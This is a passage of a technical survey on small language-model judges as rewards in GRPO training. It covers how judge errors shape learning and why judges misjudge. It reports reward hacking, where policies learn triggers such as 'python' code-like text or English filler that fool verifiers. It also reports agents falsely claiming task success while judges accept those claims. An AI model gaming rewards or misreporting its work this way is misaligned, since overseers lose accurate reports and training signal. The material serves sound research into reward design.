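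Models from the same developer aren't necessarily biased towards each other. Prasad and colleagues tested whether their judges went easier on agents from their own family and found no significant effect for either judge. But this test measured favouritism, and two models can make the same mistakes without it. Researchers can check for shared mistakes by labelling a few hundred responses, measuring the gold evaluator's own true- and false-positive rates, and counting how many of its errors the small judge repeats.

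## How a judge's errors change what the policy learns

Take the judge from the previous section, which accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of incorrect ones, and suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability π. With a reward of 1 for each acceptance and 0 for each rejection, the expected reward is simply the acceptance rate from the previous section:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\pi+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,\pi .$$

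The expected reward from this judge is 0.3 + 0.6π, where π is the policy's true success rate. The constant 0.3 has no effect on the advantages, and the rest rises with π, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest true success rate. This holds even though the judge misjudges 26% of responses when the success rate is 20%.

This argument assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, so every incorrect response has the same 30% chance of being accepted. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random noise, and calls errors systematic if they depend on the content of the prompt and response, such as a keyword. Much of the disagreement about noisy rewards arises because studies introduced different kinds of error.

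### Errors that depend only on correctness

GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the slope of 0.6 doesn't by itself give the size of the update. In a large group, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward is √(a(1−a)), where a is the acceptance rate. The average advantage of correct responses then exceeds that of incorrect ones by

$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\sqrt{a(1-a)}}=\rho\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}},$$

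where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. The fraction on the right is the gap under a perfect judge, so errors shrink the gap by exactly the correlation. At 20% success a perfect judge gives a gap of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The example judge, with a correlation of 0.49, gives 0.6/0.494 ≈ 1.22.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the left-hand expression and use it to predict a whole training run. They treat training on one prompt as a continuous process in which p = 1 − π, the share of incorrect responses, follows

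$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\sigma(p)}\;p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything on the right except TPR − FPR is positive, so the sign of that difference determines whether the policy improves. If it is positive, the share of incorrect responses falls toward zero; if it is negative, that share rises toward one; and if it is zero, the share does not change on average. As long as the difference stays positive, noise changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. By this equation, going from 20% to 80% correct takes about 1.7 times as long with the example judge as with a perfect one.

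Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write Python. They used tests as the ground truth and added artificial errors to the test results. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when the true-positive rate was above the false-positive rate and fell when it was below. The factor (1 − p)² also means that a prompt the policy never answers correctly stays unlearned, because training has no correct response to make more likely.

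### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A judge can have the same accuracy and the same two error rates but make different mistakes. Suppose that, as before, 200 of 1,000 responses are correct and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. Of the 800 incorrect responses, 240 share a style (perhaps they cite an impressive but irrelevant theorem). The judge always accepts responses in that style and rejects every other incorrect response. It still makes 240 false acceptances, so the table of counts from the previous section is unchanged.

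The favoured style earns 1.0, correct responses earn 0.9 and the other incorrect responses earn 0. The average advantages at the start of training are:

| Response | Share | Perfect judge | Random errors | One favoured style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 2.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Incorrect, favoured style | 24% | −0.50 | −0.24 | 1.18 |
| Incorrect, other | 56% | −0.50 | −0.24 | −0.85 |

Training will initially raise the share of correct responses, since they receive far more reward than most incorrect ones, but it will raise the share of the favoured style faster. The end point can be calculated because the objective penalises moving away from the reference model (see the first section). The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's expected reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.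 A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the policy can move further from the reference model to increase reward.

| Penalty β | True success, random errors | True success, favoured style | False-positive rate, favoured style | Average reward, favoured style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 31% | 29% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 36% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 23% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
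| 0.05 | over 99% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.99 |

When the judge's errors are random, weaker penalties bring the policy close to perfect. When the judge favours a particular style, true success rises to at most 36% and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. This is reward hacking, and the judge's accuracy before training does not predict it.

The example is consistent with the equation of Rad and colleagues, who note that the equation gives the direction of learning at each moment and that the error rates may drift. As other incorrect responses disappear, the favoured style makes up a growing share of those that remain, so the false-positive rate rises. True success peaks when that rate reaches 0.9, the same as the true-positive rate. A developer who correctly measured a difference of 0.6 between the two rates before training would have wrongly concluded that true success would keep rising.

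Egashira and colleagues produced these dynamics in real training runs on a task of adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. A program could check the answers, so the researchers could add errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy. They trained two models, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and OLMo3 with 7 billion, for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an error-free reward.

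Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed training but had little effect on final performance. The same was true of systematic false negatives, because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response written in English, so nearly all correct answers got zero reward at first. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo3 learned to insert repetitive English words, which kept the language detector from identifying its responses as English.

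Systematic false positives were much worse. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, so almost every response earned full reward, and the policy stopped improving before it got to the level reached with an error-free verifier. When the verifier accepted any response containing a chosen word, the effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the policy opened with that word, mostly kept its sound reasoning, and levelled off. With "python", it learned to write something resembling a program and then give an arbitrary number as the result, and its true success rate fell almost to zero.

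To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern. It is the average advantage, calculated from the true reward, of the responses that contain the pattern:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i).$$

The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one tended to lead to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually faded before they could do harm. In the worked example above, the favoured style makes up 24% of responses and has a conditional advantage of −0.5, so we would expect collapse from this pattern.

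The verifier's overall error rate predicted the damage much less well. In one experiment, the verifier accepted near-misses only above the true answer or only below it, which halved the accepted range. It made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted near-misses on both sides, yet it did more damage, especially to OLMo3. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided acceptance pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

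### What repeated calls can remove

Averaging repeated calls reduces a judge's noise but not its stable errors, as the previous section noted. Suppose first that all the errors are noise, independent from one call to the next. With five calls per response, the example judge's advantage gap rises from 1.22 to about 1.95, and with very many calls it approaches 2.5, the value for a perfect judge. Every correct response then scores close to 0.9 and every incorrect one close to 0.3, and dividing by the standard deviation scales that difference up to about 2.5.

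Averaging the judge's scores over repeated calls does not reduce its preference for the favoured style, which earns 1.0 on every call. The style's lead over correct responses in average advantage stays at about 0.2. If anything, averaging makes the preference more consistent. A correct response ties with a favoured one 90% of the time on a single call, but its average over many calls is almost always lower.

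A judge can also be wrong about a particular response on every call without its errors following a pattern that a policy could learn. Repeating the call can't remove these errors either. They partly cancel during training, though, because the policy writes new responses at every step and the errors push it in different directions.

A judge's consistency is therefore weak evidence that its verdicts are correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues had their judges assess the same responses five times and measured their accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, switching from true-or-false verdicts to ratings from 0 to 10 lowered accuracy in all four settings, although agreement between repeated calls rose in at least three of them.

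### Groups with no correct response

At a 20% success rate, a group of eight responses has a 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% chance of containing no correct one. With the true reward, all eight then get zero and the group has no effect. The example judge accepts each wrong response with probability 0.3. If its errors are independent, it gives all eight the same verdict in only 0.3⁸ + 0.7⁸ ≈ 6% of these groups and scores the responses unequally in the other 94%.

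The resulting update is as large as any other, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the rewards regardless of why they differ. If the judge accepts two responses in a group of eight incorrect ones, those two get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. A perfect judge would assign the same values to a group with two correct responses. Such updates mostly add noise when the judge's errors are random, but when the errors are systematic, the updates all push the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts, and the group has no correct response to counteract this.

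A judge's errors affect learning most on hard prompts. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one, and at 1%, 92% do. Most of what the policy learns from such prompts comes from the judge's false positives, even if its false-positive rate is no higher than on other prompts.

The group uniformity rate, the share of groups with all rewards equal, would not show this at all. On prompts with 20% success, about 17% of groups are uniform under a perfect judge but only 1.4% under the example judge, so the worse judge appears more informative. Skipping uniform groups to save computation wouldn't help either, since it would discard the all-wrong groups under a perfect judge but keep most of them under the example judge.

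### Ties, saturation and spread

Judges can also fail by giving good and bad responses the same reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues illustrate this with a group in which six responses earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, so 15 of the 28 pairs tie. The group still produces an update because the rewards aren't all equal. The response that earned 0 gets an advantage of −2.56, the one that earned 0.6 gets −0.28, and each of the other six gets 0.47. The policy learns to avoid one bad response, but the update reinforces the six tied responses equally, even if they differ in quality.

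In these experiments, ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight settings. Separating two responses helps only if the judge usually rates the better one higher, and the benefit depended on the judge. According to a 120-billion-parameter gold evaluator, policies trained on ratings scored higher than those trained on verdicts in seven of eight comparisons with the 20-billion-parameter judge, but in only three of eight with the 3-billion-parameter judge.

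In the extreme case, a judge gives nearly every response full marks. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Correct Is Not Enough* while developing TraceLift, a training method. The policy is a planner model that writes out its reasoning, and a second model with fixed weights (the executor) turns that reasoning into a program or an answer. Half of the reward depends on whether the result passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the executor's success rate.

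For the quality score they tried a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a rubric in its prompt. It gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged responses. The paper includes a lemma on what follows from this. If the judge gives every response in a group the same score c, the expected reward of a response is

$$\tfrac12(1+c)\,q-\tfrac12\,c\,q_0,$$

where q is the executor's success rate with this reasoning and q₀ is its rate without any. The last term is the same for the whole group and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor in front of q is positive and also the same for everyone. The expected rewards therefore rank responses exactly as the tests alone would, and the judge adds no ranking.

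Results with the 7-billion-parameter policy fit the lemma fairly well. On four programming benchmarks scored by running tests, the policy averaged 51.55% when trained with the saturated judge and 52.28% when trained with tests alone. It averaged 54.89% when trained with a scorer that Han and colleagues had taught to tell good reasoning from subtly damaged versions of it. The saturated judge's few scores below the maximum may have done some harm, though the difference of 0.73 points is too small to be sure.

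When a judge supplies the whole reward and most responses score near the maximum, GRPO turns trivial score differences into full-sized updates. If seven responses score 1.00 and one scores 0.99, the last gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored zero. Many differences between nearly equal scores will be noise.

Algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation have the opposite problem, because small differences in reward produce small updates. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that low reward variance across the responses a policy is likely to write to the same prompt slows training, however accurately the reward ranks responses. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of that variance, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum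 time. Training could be arbitrarily slow even with a reward that ranks every pair correctly, if it gave almost identical scores to everything the policy is likely to write.

Their main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several rewards, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold evaluator. One reward kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but compressed the differences between scores, which reduced the variance from 0.256 to 0.111. The policy's gold score rose much more slowly with this reward than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on a less accurate reward model even produced a higher gold score than training on ArmoRM itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as the gold score levelled off sooner under the inaccurate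 rewards and sometimes fell.

Across the six rewards other than ArmoRM, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold score during the first epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because there were only six rewards and one was deliberately built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy alone can be a poor guide to how fast a policy improves.

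Variance can also be useless. At 20% success, the example judge's rewards have a variance of 0.244, higher than a perfect judge's 0.16, but only 24% of it (the square of the correlation) reflects correctness. Razin and colleagues found something similar with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy they tried, and training on it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but the gold score did not rise accordingly. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy, since a reward model that clearly separates one policy's typical responses may score another's almost equally. A developer should therefore measure both variance and accuracy on responses from the policy being trained.

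### How much noise training tolerates

The most optimistic estimates come from studies that flip correct rewards at random. Lv and colleagues argued in 2025 that up to 40% of labels can be flipped with little loss. Flipping 40% of labels gives a true-positive rate of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4, so the equation of Rad and colleagues still predicts that training will succeed, but slowly. When the policy succeeds 20% of the time, the advantage gap is only 0.40, compared with 2.5 when no labels are flipped.

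Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, found random errors more costly, even at a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2. They recovered most of the loss on six mathematics benchmarks with either of two corrections. One replaces each reward R with

$$\hat R=\frac{R-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}},$$

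which on average equals the true reward. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive one leaves standardised advantages unchanged, so this correction can't affect GRPO in the form given in the first section. Without the division by the standard deviation, it makes every advantage larger by the same factor. Egashira and colleagues describe the remedy as effectively a change in learning rate, which is consistent with the view that random errors mainly cost time. A study with a fixed number of steps will still record that lost time as lost accuracy.

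Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reject the claim of robustness. They mainly dispute a result by Rulin Shao and colleagues, who reported that training on entirely incorrect reference answers came within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked that dataset with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of the supposedly incorrect answers, nearly all of which were actually correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems was 8% to 10% less accurate than one trained with correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

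The loss was smaller, at 1.5%, when 10% of the answers were wrong. When 50% were wrong, none of five improved algorithms, including the second correction of Cai and colleagues, did noticeably better than ordinary GRPO. Errors already present in a dataset also did harm. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 62% of them. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

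These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, so on any prompt a correct response was still more likely to earn a reward than an incorrect one. When a prompt's reference answer is incorrect, however, the verifier rejects every correct response, so the true-positive rate for that prompt is zero and can't exceed the false-positive rate. The average difference between the two rates across the dataset may still be positive because other prompts have correct references, but that doesn't help the policy learn the prompts with incorrect references.

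A language model judge that misunderstands a topic will make errors more like those from an incorrect reference answer than like random flips. The tolerance found in random-flip experiments is therefore best read as an upper limit for judges. It is hard to say how much lower the tolerance is for a given judge, because Egashira and colleagues planted simple errors in an arithmetic task, whereas a real judge may have many overlapping biases.

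Using the error-free verifier on some training steps can make up for some of these errors. When Egashira and colleagues used it on one step in ten, runs that had previously levelled off mostly recovered. The policy often kept the trigger, and the faulty verifier came to accept everything. But equal rewards produce no update, so from then on the policy learned only from the error-free steps. In the setting that led to collapse, using the error-free verifier on one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required using that verifier on every second step.

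## Why small judges misjudge

The harm from a judge's errors depends largely on whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn, so their causes matter. Some causes weaken as judges get bigger. A judge with 2 billion parameters often can't solve the problem it is grading, while one with 70 billion often can. Other causes remain in large commercial models, which still tend to accept a confident report of work that nobody did.

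### Problems the judge cannot solve

Mathematics is a good test of reference-free judges because a program can check the answers, and therefore the verdicts. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave eight judges problems with two worked solutions each and asked whether both, neither or only one was correct, and if only one, which. The problems came from three datasets, including GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The judges are old models by now, but they range from 2 to 72 billion parameters and were all given the same test.

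| Judge | GSM8K, all pairs | GSM8K, one correct | MATH, all pairs | MATH, one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 64% | 28% | 50% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 82% | 56% | 51% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 80% | 59% | 51% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 84% | 58% | 53% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 89% | 77% | 62% | 80% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 82% | 52% | 55% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 90% | 78% | 61% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 85% | 64% | 58% | 70% |

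The columns for pairs with one correct solution matter most for GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model judges 80% of all pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs with one correct solution.

The 2-billion-parameter Gemma judge shows how misleading an overall score can be. When both solutions to a MATH problem gave the same final answer, it was right 78% of the time, about one percentage point behind the best judge. When exactly one solution was correct, it was right 23% of the time, slightly worse than guessing at random among the four options. A judge that nearly always called the two solutions equally good would produce this pattern.

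Larger models are better judges on average, but there are exceptions. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge beat the 72-billion-parameter one on all three datasets, although the larger model was the best in the study at solving the problems. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model also did worse than its 9-billion-parameter model on all three datasets when judging pairs with one correct solution.

Stephan and colleagues did not settle whether judging accuracy follows solving accuracy. They predicted each large judge's accuracy from how well the judge and the two candidate models solved the problems, and explained 85% to 93% of the variation. But they fitted a separate regression for each judge, so the judge's own solving accuracy took only three values, one per dataset. Much of the fit must come from the candidates. Strong candidates are usually both right on easy problems, and the judges found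 those pairs easiest.

A more practical test is whether judging adds anything to solving. Having the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge choose between two candidates' answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points over the better candidate alone, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge raised it by 0.9 points. Asking the judge model to solve the problem and taking a majority vote over the three answers worked at least as well on average, which suggests that most of a judge's value on tasks like these comes from knowing the answer.

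### Style in place of substance

A judge that can't check the reasoning may instead judge a response by how it reads. Stephan and colleagues found that, on pairs with one correct solution, the large judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger candidate model had written that solution, but was often below 20% when the weaker one had.

They infer that judges favour the writing of more capable models. This is probably part of the explanation, but a selection effect also contributes. If a strong model fails a problem that a weak one solves, the problem is likely to contain a trap, and the judge may fall into it too.

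A more direct test for style used simple classifiers trained to predict the judges' verdicts. Some used the frequency of words in the two solutions, and others used short sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, which contain no mathematics. The classifiers predicted roughly 70% to 75% of the verdicts, and those using parts of speech did nearly as well as those using words.

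This doesn't mean that style determines 70% of verdicts, because always predicting a judge's most common verdict would also be right fairly often. Stronger models also write in a recognisable way and are right more often, so even a judge that checked every step would be partly predictable from style. The four judges tested had 14 to 72 billion parameters, so the result shows that larger judges have this problem too, but it doesn't show how much worse it is in small ones.

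### Leaning towards one verdict

Many judges favour one verdict regardless of what they read. The four largest judges in the mathematics study tended to approve solutions. They recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were correct, and did worst on pairs in which both were wrong.

Most of the evidence on small judges comes from tests on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking in a browser or calling a refund tool. The judge reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent succeeded. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, contains 272 runs on desktop software, and human reviewers rated about half of them successful. A Qwen2.5-VL judge with 7 billion parameters was right on 62.1% of the runs, compared with 72.8% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 71.0% for the 72-billion-parameter one. With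 one prompt, the 7-billion-parameter judge recognised only 49.2% of the failed runs and accepted the rest as successes, but with another prompt it recognised 69.2%.

Small judges can also flag correct work as faulty. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where a script produces correct runs and a program plants a single fault in copies of them, so every label is exact. A Llama 3.1 judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the 300 faulty runs, but also all 100 clean ones. With the same prompt, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones. The two models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

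The 8-billion-parameter judge identified the exact step where the fault occurred in 74% of the faulty runs, slightly more than the 14-billion-parameter judge (72%). A typical run had about six steps, so this is far better than guessing. The smaller judge's output therefore contained real information about the faults, but its yes-or-no verdicts reflected almost none of it.

*PROBE* (2026) describes a similar bias in a judge that checks whether agents followed company policies. The judge reported violations in 159 of 207 cases, while human reviewers agreed there were violations in 42. It missed only four of those 42, but wrongly flagged 121 of the other 165. In both this test and Mohammadi's, the judge had to look for faults, so the results can't distinguish a tendency to say yes from a tendency to reject. A developer can distinguish them by rewording the question so that "yes" means the agent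 did well.

How much a judge's bias matters depends on whether it returns a probability or a written verdict. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that returns a probability, on runs from *AgentRewardBench*, for which Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. With a cut-off of 0.5, Kev-4B recognised 88.0% of the successful runs, but only 65.3% of the runs it accepted were successful. The judges that wrote out their verdicts were more cautious. They recognised 35% to 65% of the successful runs, and 77% to 89% of the runs they accepted were successful.

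Kev-4B's probability that an agent had caused an unwanted side effect never exceeded 0.425, so with the same cut-off it never reported one. Its AUC for side effects was 0.617, which is poor but better than always answering "no" would achieve. Its AUC for agents stuck in a loop was 0.930. Moving the cut-off, or using the probability as the reward, keeps whatever ranking the model has. If a judge strongly favours one answer and outputs only yes or no, most responses get the same reward.

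### Verdicts that a program cannot read

Some judges fail before accuracy matters because they don't give a verdict in the required form. *CUARewardBench* reports that most models specially trained to operate computers couldn't follow the judging instructions, although they had been expected to judge computer use well. The paper attributes this to forgetting during the specialised training.

The effect on the reward depends on what the software does with a missing verdict. If it can't read 10% of verdicts and counts them as rejections, the example judge's true-positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.81 and its false-positive rate from 0.30 to 0.27. If the failures are random, the policy only learns more slowly. But if they happen more often on long responses, perhaps because the judge runs out of space before reaching a verdict, the reward will favour short ones. With a rubric of eight criteria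 and one call per criterion, a 10% failure rate leaves 57% of responses with at least one missing verdict.

Unreadable verdicts are the easiest cause to remove, even in a very small judge. The verdict can be read from token probabilities without a written answer, or software can restrict the judge's output to a fixed format. But a readable verdict can still be useless. Mohammadi restricted the output of every language model judge this way, and the 8-billion-parameter one still flagged every clean run.

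### Favouring related models

A judge might prefer responses from its own model family because they resemble what it would have written. There is little evidence that recent strong judges do this, though neither of the two tests described here used a small judge. Prasad and colleagues found no significant favouritism in theirs. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, uses Gemini 3 Flash both as the judge and as one of the agents on its leaderboard, and a small check found that the judge treated Gemini's runs much like the others.

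The bias towards stronger models described above could easily look like a judge favouring its own answers. Judges are often more capable than the models they grade, so a judge may prefer its own answers because they read like the work of a strong model.

A judge's preference for its own model family should matter less in training than in evaluation. GRPO compares responses from the same policy, so a bonus for belonging to the judge's family goes to all of them and cancels out. The preference affects the update only if some responses resemble the judge's own writing more than others do. When an evaluation compares policies from different families, the bonus can favor one policy over the other.

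### Taking the agent's word for it

Judging an agent differs from judging an essay because the ground truth lies outside the text. If the task is to change a booking, for example, the final state of the environment shows whether the agent changed it. But the judge usually sees only a record of the run, much of which the agent wrote.

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges against expert labels. Precision, the share of accepted runs that were successful, was below 70% for all of them. The best was GPT-4o at 69.8%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model of undisclosed size, scored between 60.7% and 64.5% depending on what it could see of the final web page. Precision was low partly because the agents rarely succeeded. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which reanalysed these runs, a GPT-4o judge accepted only 4.7% to 17.9% of the failures, depending on the agent.

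That range matters for training because the judges accepted failures more often from agents with higher success rates. The association was positive for all 15 evaluators in the reanalysis. With only four agents, this is weak evidence of a general rule, but it agrees with the mathematics study. If the pattern holds, a judge's false-positive rate can rise during training simply because the policy improves and its failures become more plausible.

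Lù and colleagues examined a GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found that it often repeated the agent's claims. One task was to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened one in the first row and wrote that it was the right product, and the judge agreed. In another run, the agent put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it, and the judge described the cereal as purchased.

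An experiment with GPT-4o mini supports this. When the judge saw a screenshot of the final page, its precision was 64.5% and it recognised 78.3% of successes. When it saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, the figures were 60.7% and 73.9%. Seeing the page added only about four points to each, so the judge must have relied mostly on the agent's own account.

### False success

Advani (2026) studied this weakness in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. He calls a run a false success if the agent claims to have completed the task but the environment shows that it failed. The first set of runs comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A run succeeds if the environment ends up in the required state. Agents from eight model families produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed.

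Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. In 616 failures, the agent claimed success, for example by saying a refund had gone through. In another 753, which he calls honest failures, the agent admitted failure, asked for permission to continue, or passed the customer to a person. The remaining 361 were ambiguous. A human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample of 200.

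The five judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each gave a verdict and a confidence level for about 300 runs under five prompt conditions. One prompt contained the whole run, one left out the closing message, and one left out all of the agent's prose. The other two contained the whole run plus instructions, one to work through a checklist and the other to go turn by turn.

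In both of Advani's comparisons, the AUC is the probability that the judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random run from the other group. The second set of runs comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps. Advani trained classifiers to serve as the detectors.

| False successes compared with | Judges, tau2-bench | Detectors, tau2-bench | Judges, AppWorld | Best detector, AppWorld |
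|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 0.46–0.64 | 0.83–0.85 | not tested | not tested |
| Honest failures | 0.18–0.30 | not reported | 0.27–0.54 | 0.953 |

The comparison with real successes tests whether the judge can tell failed work from finished work, which a useful reward depends on. The best AUC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, and many were close to 0.5. With about 100 runs of each kind, the margin of error is roughly 0.08, so the differences between prompts may well be due to chance.

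In the comparison with honest failures, both runs in each pair failed, so there is no correct ranking for the judges to reverse, although Advani describes their scores of 0.18 to 0.30 as systematically opposed to the truth. A judge that confidently failed both runs would score about 0.5. The low scores mean that the judges rated the run with the false claim as more complete 70% to 82% of the time. If that preference holds for runs on the same task, training on a group with no successful run would reward the agent for claiming success.

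The confident ending is one cause but can't be the only one. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as claims of success, leaving the actions unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs with explicit signs of failure. With all of the agent's prose removed, no judge scored above 0.605. The definition of false success may explain some of the remaining difficulty. It requires only a failed run and a confident message, so it includes runs in which the agent issued a refund of the wrong amount and the record shows a tool call that worked.

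On AppWorld, agents write code that calls the apps, and tests check the final state. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Advani used 1,425 failed runs that agents had recorded as "success" and 454 that they had recorded as "fail". Three of the judges received 200 of these runs as lists of app calls, sometimes with the task description, and scored between 0.27 and 0.54.

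He concludes that the judges took long sequences of actions as a sign that the task was complete. The average lengths only partly support this. Agents with false successes made more calls than honest ones on the hardest tasks (51 versus 34), but fewer on the easiest (23 versus 37).

The detector that reached 0.953 is much simpler than a language model. It counts the calls and pairs of consecutive calls in a run, gives more weight to rare ones, and passes the counts to a few hundred small decision trees. Advani trained it on labeled runs and tested it on tasks outside the training set. Runs that mostly read data and changed nothing tended to be false successes, while repeated attempts to place an order suggested an honest failure.

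The gap between 0.953 and 0.54 makes the judges look worse than they are. Advani trained the detector to predict which failed agents would claim success, but asked the judges whether the task was complete, and the right answer was "no" for every run. The tau2-bench test that included real successes is a fairer comparison. When each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious, a detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But a detector needs labels from its own domain. Training on airline tasks and testing on retail tasks, or the reverse, cut the AUC to between 0.66 and 0.70.

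### What the judge can see

Even a larger judge can't detect a fault that is missing from its input. Mohammadi gave the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge only the customer's request and the agent's reply, then planted faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the clean versions at exactly the same rates because its input was identical. When it was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all of those faults and none of the clean runs.

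Even then, the judge hardly checked the reply. Mohammadi also added false promises to some replies, using four invented sentences. The judge flagged one of the sentences every time but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

The judge can also be given a reference answer. Advani gave three judges the full tau2-bench task specification, including the list of expected actions. The AUC rose from 0.576 with the plain prompt to 0.632 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.488 to 0.529 for GPT-4o, and stayed at 0.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The differences are all within the margin of error. A reference should help more in mathematics, where the judge may only have to compare two numbers, than in a long agent run, where it has to find the relevant actions and check their details.

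The input can also lose information before it reaches the judge. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI, a judge gave a score of 0.5 to a financial memo that the researchers knew was perfect. The software that converted the file to text had dropped the charts, and the judge had marked the chart criteria as met while noting that it couldn't verify the data. When a vision model was used to read the charts, the score rose to 0.98. The better input also exposed a real error in another model's memo, where a chart showed a loss as a gain.

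Judges are much more accurate when they can see what the agent changed. In *APEX-Agents*, the judge gets the task, the agent's output, a log of the agent's changes and one criterion, but not the run. It agreed with human labels 98.5% of the time. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could inspect the environment with tools scored about 13 points higher on average than the same models without tools, and weaker models with tools matched leading models without them. For a developer with a small judge, giving it access to the final state may help more than switching to a larger model.

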